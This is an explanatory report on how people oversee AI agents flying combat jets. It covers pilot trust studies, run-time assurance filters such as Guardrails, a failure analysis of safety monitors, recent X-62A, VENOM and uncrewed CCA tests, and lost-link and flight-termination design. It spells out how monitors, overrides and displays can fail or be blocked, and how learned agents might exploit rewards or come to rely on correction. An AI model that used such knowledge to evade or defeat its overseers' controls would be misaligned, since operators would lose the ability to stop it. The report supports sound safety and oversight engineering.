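Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* reports that SoarTech led the first phase, working with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. They modelled trust from the pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data. The next step was to compare that trust with what the agent could do.

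Much of the flying took place in Iowa's L-29 jet trainers. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriately an agent behaved in dogfights against opponents at three levels of difficulty. A human pilot carried out the agent's instructions. The ratings varied with the difficulty of the opponent, which suggests that pilots' opinions of an agent depend partly on the fight they see, though six people is a very small sample.

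Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried to measure trust from behaviour. In nine live-flight scenarios, nine pilots did a mission management task while monitoring an agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and performance on the task. They identified three possible signs of trust: whether pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their attention between the agent and the task, and how hard they were working. They used traditional questionnaires to validate these measures.

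Researchers can take these measures during a fight, which is an advantage over asking pilots afterwards. But Highland and colleagues had not yet worked out how to classify trust as appropriate, too high or too low, which is the hardest part. Frequent glances and an early disengagement are signs of low trust, but low trust may be appropriate if the agent is poor. To judge whether it is, researchers need to know how reliable the agent is, and the dogfight record is too short to establish that.

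*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, that tried to direct pilots' attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without an attention calibration system. With the system, they performed better, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots trusted the agent too little without the system. The experiment only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft, so the results do not establish whether the extra trust would have been justified with a real agent.

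DARPA also held a trust exercise in simulators in January 2023 and planned follow-on flights in the X-62A for later that year. Results from those flights would be more informative, since a real agent could surprise the pilot. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reanalyses old flight tests of an automated aircraft to study how trust develops over time, and the Air Force could do the same with the X-62A's disengagement logs.

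### How trust changes the moment of intervention

Trust matters most when a pilot has to act before a problem is clear. Officials gave a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, for the 2023 dogfights. If two jets are on a nose-to-nose collision course at that speed, the safety pilot needs about one second to disengage the agent and start turning, then another 1.9 seconds at 9 g to move 500 feet sideways. The pilot must therefore decide while the jets are at least 5,100 feet apart, unless the other pilot also turns away.

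At that distance, an agent that will turn in time may look exactly like one that will not, so the pilot has to rely largely on prior beliefs about the agent. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a wasted set-up, breaking off is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.01 percent. A pilot who thinks the agent fails to turn once in 1,000 passes should therefore break off every time, while one who thinks it fails once in 100,000 should let it continue. Even 250 clean set-ups could not settle which pilot is right.

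A pilot who trusts the agent too little will keep stopping it when it would have turned away safely, which wastes flights and can leave it unclear whether the agent would have turned. With too much trust, the pilot is more likely to look away and won't decide to intervene until something looks wrong, when it may be too late. A pilot who checks on the agent every four seconds will notice a sudden problem two seconds late on average, and in that time the jets close another 3,500 feet.

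The X-62A's safety pilots could watch the agent the whole time, so their job was easier than the one future pilots would have under ACE's plans. But the closest passes left only about a second to react, so watching alone could not have protected them. The testers must have relied on keeping the flight paths apart well before that point, though they have not published by how much.

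## Software that limits the aircraft in flight: the Guardrails tests

A safety trip on the X-62A protects the crew by ending the test. This is a bigger problem for a dogfighting agent, which spends much of its time close to several limits, than for an agent that rarely comes near one. Some engineers have therefore built software that keeps the aircraft inside its limits while the agent or pilot continues flying.

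Such software is a form of run-time assurance, and Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three designs. A filtering system makes small corrections to the controller's commands. A switching system replaces them with a planned safety manoeuvre and then hands control back. A latched system also takes over, but keeps control until the aircraft meets a preset condition. Fighter pilots already know one example, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the jet will hit the ground.

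### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Engineers first write the limit as a safety function h, which is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, h can be the height above the floor. A filter that waited for h to reach zero would act too late, because a descending jet cannot level off instantly. The filter therefore also limits how fast h may fall:

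dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the rate γ. If γ were 0.2 per second (an illustrative figure, not one from the X-62A), an aircraft 500 feet above the floor could descend at up to 100 feet per second, and an aircraft 100 feet above it at up to 20. An aircraft that started 500 feet above the floor and always descended as fast as the rule allows would be 184 feet above it after five seconds and 68 feet after ten, and in theory would never reach it.

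Strictly, h is a control barrier function only if some control input can satisfy this condition from every safe state. Height alone fails that test, since no stick movement changes the descent rate instantly. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, describe a standard remedy, which is to add the rate of change to the function:

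h + (dh/dt) / γ

In the illustration, an aircraft at 500 feet descending at 100 feet per second gets a value of 500 − 100/0.2 = 0. The filter treats the aircraft as already at the limit and starts to slow its descent.

The aircraft must also be able to pull up hard enough to follow the rule exactly. This requires an upward acceleration of γ²h, which is largest far from the floor, where the rule allows the fastest descent.

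| Height above the floor | Fastest descent allowed | Upward acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | 1,000 ft/s | 6.2 g |
| 1,000 ft | 200 ft/s | 1.2 g |
| 500 ft | 100 ft/s | 0.6 g |
| 100 ft | 20 ft/s | 0.1 g |

A jet limited to 4 g has roughly 3 g left to slow its descent, because it needs 1 g just to stay level. Above about 2,400 feet, the rule in this example would allow the jet to descend too fast to slow down in time to keep following the rule. Halving γ to 0.1, the value Molnar and colleagues use, cuts the required acceleration to a quarter but also halves the descent rate allowed at every height. Their filter has no hard limits on the controls. They tuned it to keep the commands reasonable in their simulations, and they acknowledge that simply capping the commands would void the mathematical guarantee.

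One of their simulations shows how a filter can satisfy its condition in a useless way. The filter had to enforce a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross, using a safety function that depended on position and velocity but not on roll angle. An aircraft has to roll to turn, so this filter could not turn it. Instead, it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in front of the fence, which keeps h positive but would make a real jet fall out of the sky. A second version that included the turning rate steered the simulated aircraft around another aircraft and then along the fence.

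This resembles the problem with shaped rewards in AlphaDogfight. The mathematical guarantee covers only what the designer wrote down, and here the designer had left out the requirement that aircraft keep moving.

### Checking that an escape still works

Singletary and colleagues' system, Guardrails, keeps checking whether a planned escape, the backup manoeuvre, would still work if it began now. It does this instead of enforcing the condition on how fast h may fall.

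On the X-62A, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever was shorter. Turning takes the jet away from a fence, and staying level keeps it from crossing an altitude floor or ceiling. A level turn requires 2 g at 60 degrees of bank and 3.9 g at 75 degrees. At 400 knots, the 60-degree turn has a radius of about 8,200 feet, so a jet flying straight at a fence has to start turning at least that far from it.

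Guardrails simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It also checks that the turn ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain. The lower of the two results, here called m, determines how much control the backup gets:

λ = e^(−βm) while m is positive, and λ = 1 otherwise

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

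λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how suddenly λ rises.

Suppose β is 0.2 per second and Guardrails measures the margin as time left before the fence. The pilot commands a roll towards the fence at 60 degrees per second, while the backup commands a roll away from it at 20 degrees per second. With five seconds left, λ is 0.37 and the jet still rolls towards the fence at about 30 degrees per second. With 1.4 seconds left, λ is 0.75, the two commands cancel, and the jet stops rolling. If the pilot commands a faster roll, the jet gets closer to the fence before it stops rolling, but at zero margin the pilot's command has no effect.

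This method handles the jet's physical limits better than a rule about h alone, because the simulated turn uses only controls the jet has. It also needs less computation than filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step. An earlier version, described in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, ran on a ten-gram microcontroller and kept a human-piloted drone inside a geofence at over 100 kilometres per hour. A jet cannot stop in mid-air as a drone can, so it needed a different backup manoeuvre.

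The guarantee holds for the software's simplified model of the aircraft, which treats the jet as a single point, assumes it flies exactly where its nose points, and ignores wind. Guardrails controlled the roll rate and the load factor (the g-force along the jet's vertical axis), but not the throttle or speed.

### Fourteen tests with a human pilot

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, in 14 test points over five flights. The paper's introduction describes the work as demonstrating Guardrails supervising AI-based flight controllers as well as human pilots, but a person supplied the commands throughout these tests, and no learned agent flew under Guardrails.

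The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues describe six of the tests in detail.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load went over the limit by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 ft, ceiling at 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced gently near a limit |
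| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, nose about five degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and g limits | Attacked the fence from one side, flew away, then attacked it again while descending | Guardrails took over twice and returned control each time |
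| Geofence, floor and g limits | Made repeated attempts over ten minutes | The jet crossed neither the fence nor the floor, but slightly exceeded the g limits |

Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points were completed with a success rate of 100 percent, although the jet exceeded the g limits in several tests. They call these violations minor and explain that Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the jet responded after a short delay and then overshot the command. The software modeled this response as a simple lag that never overshoots, whereas the real controls behave in a more complicated way.

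An overshoot of half a g is harmless when the limit is 4 g and the airframe can take far more. But if engineers set the software's limit at the same value as a safety trip, the overshoot would set off the trip that the software was meant to avoid. A lower limit would solve this but make the jet somewhat less manoeuvrable. For the fence and altitude limits, the paper plots the jet's path but does not state the closest approach in feet, so readers cannot easily tell how much room was left.

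Blending caused the bouncing near the altitude limits. When the pilot flew towards a limit, λ rose and the backup pushed the jet away. That increased the margin, so λ fell and the pilot's command took effect again. A steeper blending function would reduce the motion but leave the pilot with less control near the limit, and the team chose to preserve the pilot's control. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) reports a similar oscillation in a simulated aircraft. Blending kept the aircraft inside a geofence but made the roll command switch back and forth. The filter the paper proposes moved smoothly between the two commands in the same simulation.

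Guardrails also acted earlier than necessary near the floor. This is the safer error, but it takes away airspace an agent could have used to fight. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. The software had no limit that would have prevented this, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and the angle of the airflow.

The pilot's influence over the jet varied by test. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some influence. During the attack on the geofence, λ was close to 1 for about 25 seconds, and the pilot's stick had almost no effect on the jet's roll. A person could still switch the software off, and the test that combined the geofence and the altitude floor ended when the pilot took over. The paper does not give a reason for the takeover, which may have been the planned ending.

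The results warrant some caution because Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software of this kind, and the paper leaves out the exact design of the backup controller. But the flights establish that the method can hold a real fighter at a fixed boundary even when a determined pilot tries to cross it, which simulations could not show.

### Would it work around a learned agent?

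The case that Guardrails would also limit an AI agent is fairly strong. The software treats the roll rate and load factor it receives the same way regardless of who sent them, and its mathematical guarantee does not depend on the pilot behaving sensibly. A test pilot who tries to cross a fence is probably a harder test of the software than an agent that merely has no reason to avoid it.

Even so, an agent may fly in ways that these pilots did not. It can reverse its commands many times a second, which would demand more of the simple model of the controls that already caused the overshoots. ACE's agents also commanded the throttle and rudder, which Guardrails left alone. Engineers would have to decide what happens when, for example, an agent cuts the throttle during a hard turn away from the fence.

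Molnar and colleagues partly tested this in their 2024 simulation. They put a filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and flew both in a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. The network set power, roll rate and load factor. When another aircraft got in the way, the filter changed those commands, and the simulated jet avoided a collision. The filter used the much simpler aircraft model described earlier, so the result suggests that a filter can tolerate some error in its model.

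But the network's task was only to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level, not to dogfight, and nothing in that task called for resisting a correction. Molnar and colleagues report one scenario, with the filter tuned so that the simulated jet also stayed within its other limits, and they call it a first step. The test did not simulate Guardrails, because the filter solved for the nearest safe command instead of blending in a backup manoeuvre.

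Collision avoidance would be much harder in a dogfight than in the simplified simulations by Molnar and colleagues. In those, the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, and the filter had to keep the two only 30 metres apart, about a fifth of the Air Force's 500-foot bubble. An opponent that turns at 9 g can be 580 feet from its predicted position after two seconds.

A simple filter might also stop the fight altogether. With γ at 0.1 per second and a 500-foot bubble, it would have to start slowing two jets approaching head-on at 400 knots each when they were still 14,000 feet apart, well outside the gun zone in AlphaDogfight, which began at 3,000 feet. A system that checked for a workable escape could wait until they were about 2,500 feet apart in the ideal case, where the opponent holds its course and the agent's jet can turn at 9 g immediately. Singletary and colleagues propose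 adding an evasive manoeuvre of this kind to Guardrails, but their flights included no other aircraft to avoid.

Hobbs and colleagues planned to compare a network trained with run-time assurance against one trained without it. A network trained without it will face corrections in flight that it never experienced in the simulator. One trained with it may never learn to avoid the floor, because the software always prevents the crash. Such a network would be dangerous if the software failed or somebody switched it off. A penalty for each correction, or for flying low as in PHANG-MAN's reward, would encourage the network to avoid the floor on its own.

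### How the protection can fail

In 2022, before any of the Guardrails flights, Hobbs and colleagues analysed these risks for a hypothetical formation flight they called Have Leash. A filter would work alongside the safety trips and the safety pilot.

Their method, systems theoretic process analysis, is to examine every command or piece of information that passes between the parts of the system and work out what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early or late. This can reveal accidents caused by broken parts, and also those in which each part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

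Wrong data is the most obvious danger. The filter needs the positions of both aircraft, and if the other aircraft's report is wrong, the filter may steer the jet into the collision it is supposed to prevent. A report can also be misleading if its position and speed were each correct but measured at different times. Hobbs and colleagues propose that the software compare each report with earlier ones and warn the pilot about implausible values. The pilot can also check by looking out of the window, which does not depend on the same sensors.

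The filter's model may not fit the situation, for instance if the air meets the wing at an angle outside the range engineers designed the filter for. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work everywhere the safety trips allow the jet to fly. Mismatched units could cause a similar failure. If the filter sends a speed of 400 feet per second and the next component reads it as 400 knots, the jet's target speed will be about 70 percent too high.

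The filter may sometimes fail to produce a safe command, either because its calculation finishes too late or because the jet is already in a position from which no command is safe. The second case could arise if someone switches the filter off and then on again after the jet has crossed a limit. The guarantee applies only to an aircraft that starts inside its limits, so Hobbs and colleagues want the display to warn the crew before they re-engage the filter.

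The filter can also create danger by enforcing its limits. It would have no information about jet wash, the disturbed air behind another aircraft, so it could steer the jet into that air to avoid a collision. If the jet stayed there long enough, it could go out of control. Hobbs and colleagues leave this risk to the safety pilot and require pilots to know which hazards the filter does not cover.

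Unwanted activation is less dramatic but probably more common. Near a limit, small measurement errors can make the software act when the aircraft is safe. This spoils the manoeuvre if the software makes a correction, or ends the test if it trips. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. Hobbs and colleagues say designers should set acceptable rates for both kinds of mistake, but do not propose numbers.

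Perhaps the most worrying failures are those in which the display is wrong about who is flying. If the monitor has handed control to the safety pilot but the display still shows the agent in charge, the pilot may not realise that nobody is flying the jet. If the display shows the pilot in charge while the agent is still flying, the pilot may take the controls unnecessarily and ruin the test. Bowers and Thomas found a similar ambiguity in the XQ-58A's display.

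In the design for Have Leash, the pilot's command to take over passed through the same monitor that triggered the automatic trips, so a single fault in the monitor could block both. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to hand control to the pilot whenever it has a fault, and recommend two to four separate paths for the pilot's control signals. They also consider that the pilot may be unable to help, since an agent could stay within every limit and still exhaust the pilot with hard turns.

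The analysis lists ways a system might fail but does not estimate how likely they are, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as work in progress. The Guardrails flights later produced milder versions of two of these problems, the error in the model of the controls and the early activation near the floor.

### HAVE HOLIDAYS

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School flew a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS on the X-62A. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the programme included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within operational limits set by users. The team also installed an autonomous agent from a "non-prime, third-party" supplier, presumably a company other than the aircraft's main contractors.

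The official description does not say whether the rules limited this agent. Kohler lists the rules and the agent as separate parts of the programme. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that the team integrated the agent to evaluate the safety rules. That would be a sensible test, because rules meant for any agent should work with one their designers did not build. But DefenseScoop attributes its account to the Air Force and may have read more into the release than it contains. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) keeps the two separate, as the release does.

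The Air Force has not named the agent or said whether it was a trained neural network. It has not published the limits or said how the software enforced them or how often it intervened. The rules could be a version of Guardrails, which its developers had flown on the same jet 19 months earlier, but the description would fit almost any kind of run-time assurance.

The aircraft still carried a crew, so the new rules did not have to replace people as the last protection. A U.S. Air Force photo caption describes a squadron commander and a flight test engineer after a HAVE HOLIDAYS mission on 29 April.

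## American tests of 2025 and 2026: from a cockpit switch to aircraft without a pilot

A safety pilot sat in the back seat whenever an agent flew the X-62A. In 2025 and 2026, the U.S. Air Force gave agents new tasks on that aircraft, such as evading missiles and intercepting a target with a real sensor. It then let an agent fly an otherwise ordinary F-16. It also began flying two new uncrewed fighters, and people can stop their software only by radio.

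### Have Remy: evading a simulated missile

In autumn 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A with AI agents that tried to evade simulated surface-to-air missiles. They had developed the agents with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, in a project called Have Remy. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, and Aerospace America reports half a dozen flights. According to Lockheed Martin, none of its AI systems had directly controlled the X-62A before, so its PHANG-MAN agent cannot have flown the aircraft earlier.

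The team first trained dozens of agents with domain randomisation, which varies the simulation from one run to the next. For example, the simulated jet might be heavier in some runs and slower to respond in others. The agent has to find tactics that work across all these variations, whose range should include the real jet's behaviour. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five reached the aircraft.

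Randomising an aircraft's characteristics during training can reduce performance, because an agent that has to be ready for a sluggish jet cannot make full use of a responsive one. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a drone's controller while varying the aircraft's characteristics by up to 30 percent. The controller worked in real flight, but the researchers write that so much variation degrades performance and may not be necessary.

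The best public statement of the agents' objective comes from OJ Sanchez, who was head of Skunk Works when the company announced the tests. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), Sanchez says that the aircraft responded in a way "to keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft". A reward has to be more specific than that. A jet can use up nearly all its speed and height escaping one missile and then be unable to escape the next. Somebody had to decide how much the remaining speed and height were worth, and Lockheed Martin does not explain how in its account. The students helped shape the training, so the reward may partly reflect their judgment, just as PHANG-MAN's reward reflected the judgment of the pilots who watched its playbacks.

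The limits are a little clearer. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agents pulled just under 6 g, "right at the aircraft's limit", and stayed above minimum speeds. The aircraft's simulation system had a higher limit, 6.8 g, in 2001. If a 6 g limit also applied in the 2023 dogfights, the agents' tightest turns were about 50 percent wider than those of an opponent pulling 9 g at the same speed.

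The participants wanted to know whether agents trained this way could move from simulation to a real jet, and all of them thought they could. They did not report how many missiles the agents evaded. They told Aerospace America that this was not the point, since some scenarios left no way to escape.

### A left turn with the wings banked right

Most of the time, the agents did what pilots would do, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing. Wang and the pilot floated out of their seats as the jet went into a dive.

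The manoeuvre makes sense mechanically. Wings normally push an aircraft towards its own top side, so a jet banked to the right turns right. If the agent pushes the nose down hard enough to reverse the lift, the jet turns left and descends. For example, at 60 degrees of bank and −2 g, it accelerates to the left at 1.7 g and downwards at 2 g, because the downward force from the wings adds to gravity. After three seconds it is descending at about 190 feet per second.

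Pilots avoid such turns partly because people tolerate negative g badly. An agent trained in simulation feels no discomfort, so it has no reason to avoid negative g unless the reward penalizes it or a limit restricts it. The published accounts do not report whether Have Remy's training included either, or whether the turn helped. It may have been a clumsy left turn, or a good way to enter a dive, which gains speed and draws the missile into thicker air that slows it down. Sanchez expects the technology to inform uncrewed aircraft as well, where pilot discomfort would not matter.

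Lockheed Martin also tried out software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This could catch problems that safety trips miss, because the trips react only to the state of the jet. An agent that starts flying differently than it did in simulation may have met a situation its training did not cover, and the software could warn the pilot before the jet reaches any limit. A close match is less informative, because the software would have had no reason to flag the agent's odd left turn if the agent had also made it in the simulator.

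Deciding what counts as a match is also hard. PHANG-MAN's developers found that differences of one part in a million could change the outcome of a fight, so a real flight will soon diverge from any single simulated one. Engineers probably have to compare it with a range of simulated flights. A wide range will hide real changes in behaviour, while a narrow one will cause false alarms. Lockheed Martin does not say how it handled this, whether the software ran during the flights or only afterwards, or whether the software could disengage an agent.

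The crew started each run from a tablet and took over when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety parameter. Autonomy Global reports that no pilot had to intervene, which presumably means nobody had to end a run early. This doesn't cover the runs that ended because the agent exceeded a safety parameter, and neither account gives the number of those runs.

### HAVE HEAT: intercepts with a real sensor

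The agents in the ACE dogfights did not have to find their opponent. *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*, from TWZ (formerly The War Zone), notes that the X-62A and the crewed F-16 exchanged data directly throughout. In April 2026, the HAVE HEAT programme replaced this exchange with the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor carried under the X-62A's body. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 trainer in eight flights.

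An infrared sensor of this kind only receives, so it does not reveal the aircraft that carries it. But it measures direction much better than distance. One way to estimate the distance is to fly across the line of sight and see how much the direction changes. If R is the distance, δ the error in the measured direction (in radians) and b how far the jet has moved sideways, the error in the distance is roughly

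R² · δ / b

With a direction error of a tenth of a degree and a sideways movement of 6,000 feet, the distance estimate is off by about 4,300 feet at 20 nautical miles, 1,100 feet at ten and 40 feet at two. These inputs are illustrative, since the pod's accuracy is not public. If the target turns in the meantime, the errors are larger.

An agent that works from such a sensor has to reach the target without losing track of it, and these aims can conflict. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes a controller that received large rewards for keeping the target in sight, and acknowledges that this steered its behaviour significantly. Such a reward discourages any path that briefly hides the target, even a quicker one. HAVE HEAT's agents may have had a similar incentive, but Lockheed Martin's release does not describe their reward. It gives only the test's objective,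 which was to show that the X-62A can use real sensor data to inform an agent's behaviour.

The release also calls the intercepts successful and says that the agent flew into "a tactical intercept position", but it doesn't give the distance or angle this required. It doesn't say whether the T-38 manoeuvred, or whether the agents made more than 27 attempts. Even if they made only 27 and all succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 90 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. TWZ writes that the agent spotted and tracked the other aircraft, but according to Lockheed Martin, the pod did the tracking and the agent did the flying.

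The X-62A still carried people. A photograph that DefenseScoop published shows a crew of two leaving for a HAVE HEAT flight on 16 April, so the usual safety switch was presumably available. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force's release, by Kohler, mentions interventions or explains how the testers kept the two jets apart. The T-38 could have sent its position to separate safety software while the agent used only the pod, which would have been a sensible precaution.

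### VENOM: an agent in an ordinary F-16

The Air Force has only one X-62A. To test agents on more aircraft, it has been modifying six F-16s under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). The first modified F-16 flew about two years after the work began, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that pilots first checked the aircraft in June 2026 and that an agent controlled it in flight a month later.

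DARPA (2026) describes a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot in the cockpit moves between human and AI control with one switch.

Leaving the core software unchanged has the same advantage as keeping the X-62A's old safety trips. The Air Force has decades of experience with how an F-16 behaves, and much of it should still apply once the pilot has switched the agent off. But unlike the X-62A, an ordinary F-16 cannot imitate the simulated aircraft in which the agent trained, so the agent has to cope with how the real aircraft differs from the simulation. One possible way to prepare it is domain randomisation, which varies the simulation during training.

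The only override DARPA's release describes is the pilot's switch. The modified jets may also have automatic safety trips, and the F-16's own software presumably still limits how hard an agent can maneuver, but the release mentions neither. It also omits who developed the agent, what task it flew, and what its training rewarded.

Automating the sensors gives the agent a new influence over what the pilot can know about the fight, because an agent that aims the radar determines what the aircraft detects. The switch returns the controls at once, but the pilot may then need several seconds to find an aircraft that the radar was not pointed at.

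### What the AIR programme adds

DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which develops agents for fights beyond visual range involving several aircraft. The longer-term aim is for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. In 2025, Search criticised the X-62A tests for lacking real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. HAVE HEAT provided a real sensor, and AIR is supposed to bring agents closer to contested environments and uncooperative opponents.

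Pilots would have more time to intervene than in a dogfight, but much less information for judging the agent. Two jets 40 nautical miles apart with a combined speed of 1,000 knots take nearly two and a half minutes to meet, whereas the closest passes in 2023 left about a second.

In a dogfight, the pilot can check the agent's information by looking out of the window. At 40 miles, the pilot sees only a symbol on a display, drawn from the same data the agent uses. If the data put the enemy in the wrong place, both will probably make the same mistake.

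A missile's range is also much less definite than the gun cone in AlphaDogfight, because it depends on what the target does. A target that turns away and flies at 600 knots covers ten nautical miles during a one-minute missile flight. A shot that was well within range when the agent fired may therefore fall short, and the pilot cannot tell at the time whether the agent chose badly or the opponent reacted well.

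With several aircraft, even the flight path is ambiguous. An agent that flies towards the enemy alone may be making a mistake or drawing a missile so that another aircraft can shoot. To tell which, the pilot has to understand the plan for the whole group. The pilot also has less attention for each aircraft. Someone who checks one of four agents every four seconds sees each one every 16 seconds, and will notice a sudden problem eight seconds late on average.

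Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. His successor, Patrick Highland, had tried to measure pilots' trust from their eye movements and disengagements. In the dogfight experiments, pilots could see most of what the agent was doing. Beyond visual range, their trust will depend more on the agent's past record and on what the display shows.

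### Fighters without a cockpit

General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, prototypes for the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. According to the Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, the service uses the prototypes to evaluate airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission system integration.

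Anduril stressed that the YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). Broadly, this means that software flies the aircraft and a person assigns its tasks. The Aviationist expects the first CCAs to taxi, take off, patrol between set points, return and land on their own. An operator who wants to change what such an aircraft is doing has to send a new instruction, such as to hold or return, and rely on the onboard software to carry it out, because they cannot take the stick themselves.

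That operator may be busy flying a fighter. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Air Force demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22, which has only one seat. General Atomics' older MQ-20, which the Air Force uses as a stand-in for CCAs, had already flown in pairing tests with F-22s and had used the same infrared pod as HAVE HEAT to detect and track targets.

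The 2023 flights of the XQ-58A are the most detailed public example of human authority over a learned agent on an uncrewed jet. If the radio link had failed, the remote pilot could not have disabled the agent. Only the command limits and automatic shutdown would have remained, and Bowers and Thomas found gaps in both.

The CCA tests became more realistic in the second half of 2026. The Air Force held an operational test at Creech Air Force Base in July, and *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the drones would join an exercise called Emerald Flag. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that by 1 December a YFQ-42A had fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

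### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) announced a pause in flying while the company looked for the cause. Six weeks later, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that the aircraft was a total loss and that the autopilot had miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flights.

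An autopilot needs accurate figures for weight and centre of gravity to fly well. Lift rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than its autopilot assumes needs about 5 percent more speed to stay up at the same angle of attack. If the centre of gravity is further back than assumed, the aircraft is less stable, and the usual tail movement pitches the nose too far up or down. General Atomics does not say in which direction the figures were wrong or how the aircraft lost control.

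Aviation Week calls the autopilot a newly designed, high-performance system for the CCA prototype. Neither General Atomics' account nor the summary of Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes it as a trained network, so the crash is not evidence of a learned agent misbehaving.

The YFQ-42A failure exposes a weakness in how people can override an uncrewed aircraft. When a pilot disengages an agent on the X-62A, the aircraft falls back on F-16 flight controls that engineers have known for decades. A CCA has to fall back on its own autopilot, which is what failed on the YFQ-42A. An operator who noticed the problem could have ordered a climb or a return, but the faulty autopilot would presumably have had to fly it. The failure also came so soon after take-off that there was very little time to intervene. General Atomics does not say whether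 anyone tried.

### When the radio link fails

Before take-off, the crew normally loads an uncrewed aircraft with a plan to follow if it loses contact. Software aboard counts the seconds since the last message, and once the count passes a set limit, the aircraft follows the plan. Typically, it flies to a place where it may regain contact, then goes home to land.

A short limit stops an aircraft before it goes far on its own. At 400 knots, it travels more than one nautical mile in ten seconds and more than three in 30. But a short limit also ends missions over brief signal interruptions, which are likely when a fighter banks and its body blocks the antenna.

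Flight termination deliberately ends the flight of an aircraft that crews cannot bring back safely, for instance by shutting down the engine or locking the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls. The system should have its own receiver and power so that a fault in the flight software cannot block it. On American test ranges, safety staff who do not answer to the test team usually have the authority to order termination, since their main task is to protect people outside the range.

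Safety staff have to decide early. Without air resistance, an aircraft that lost power at 30,000 feet and 400 knots would fall for about 43 seconds and travel nearly five nautical miles forward. Air resistance slows a real aircraft, but a damaged one may also glide, so safety staff need a wide margin around the range.

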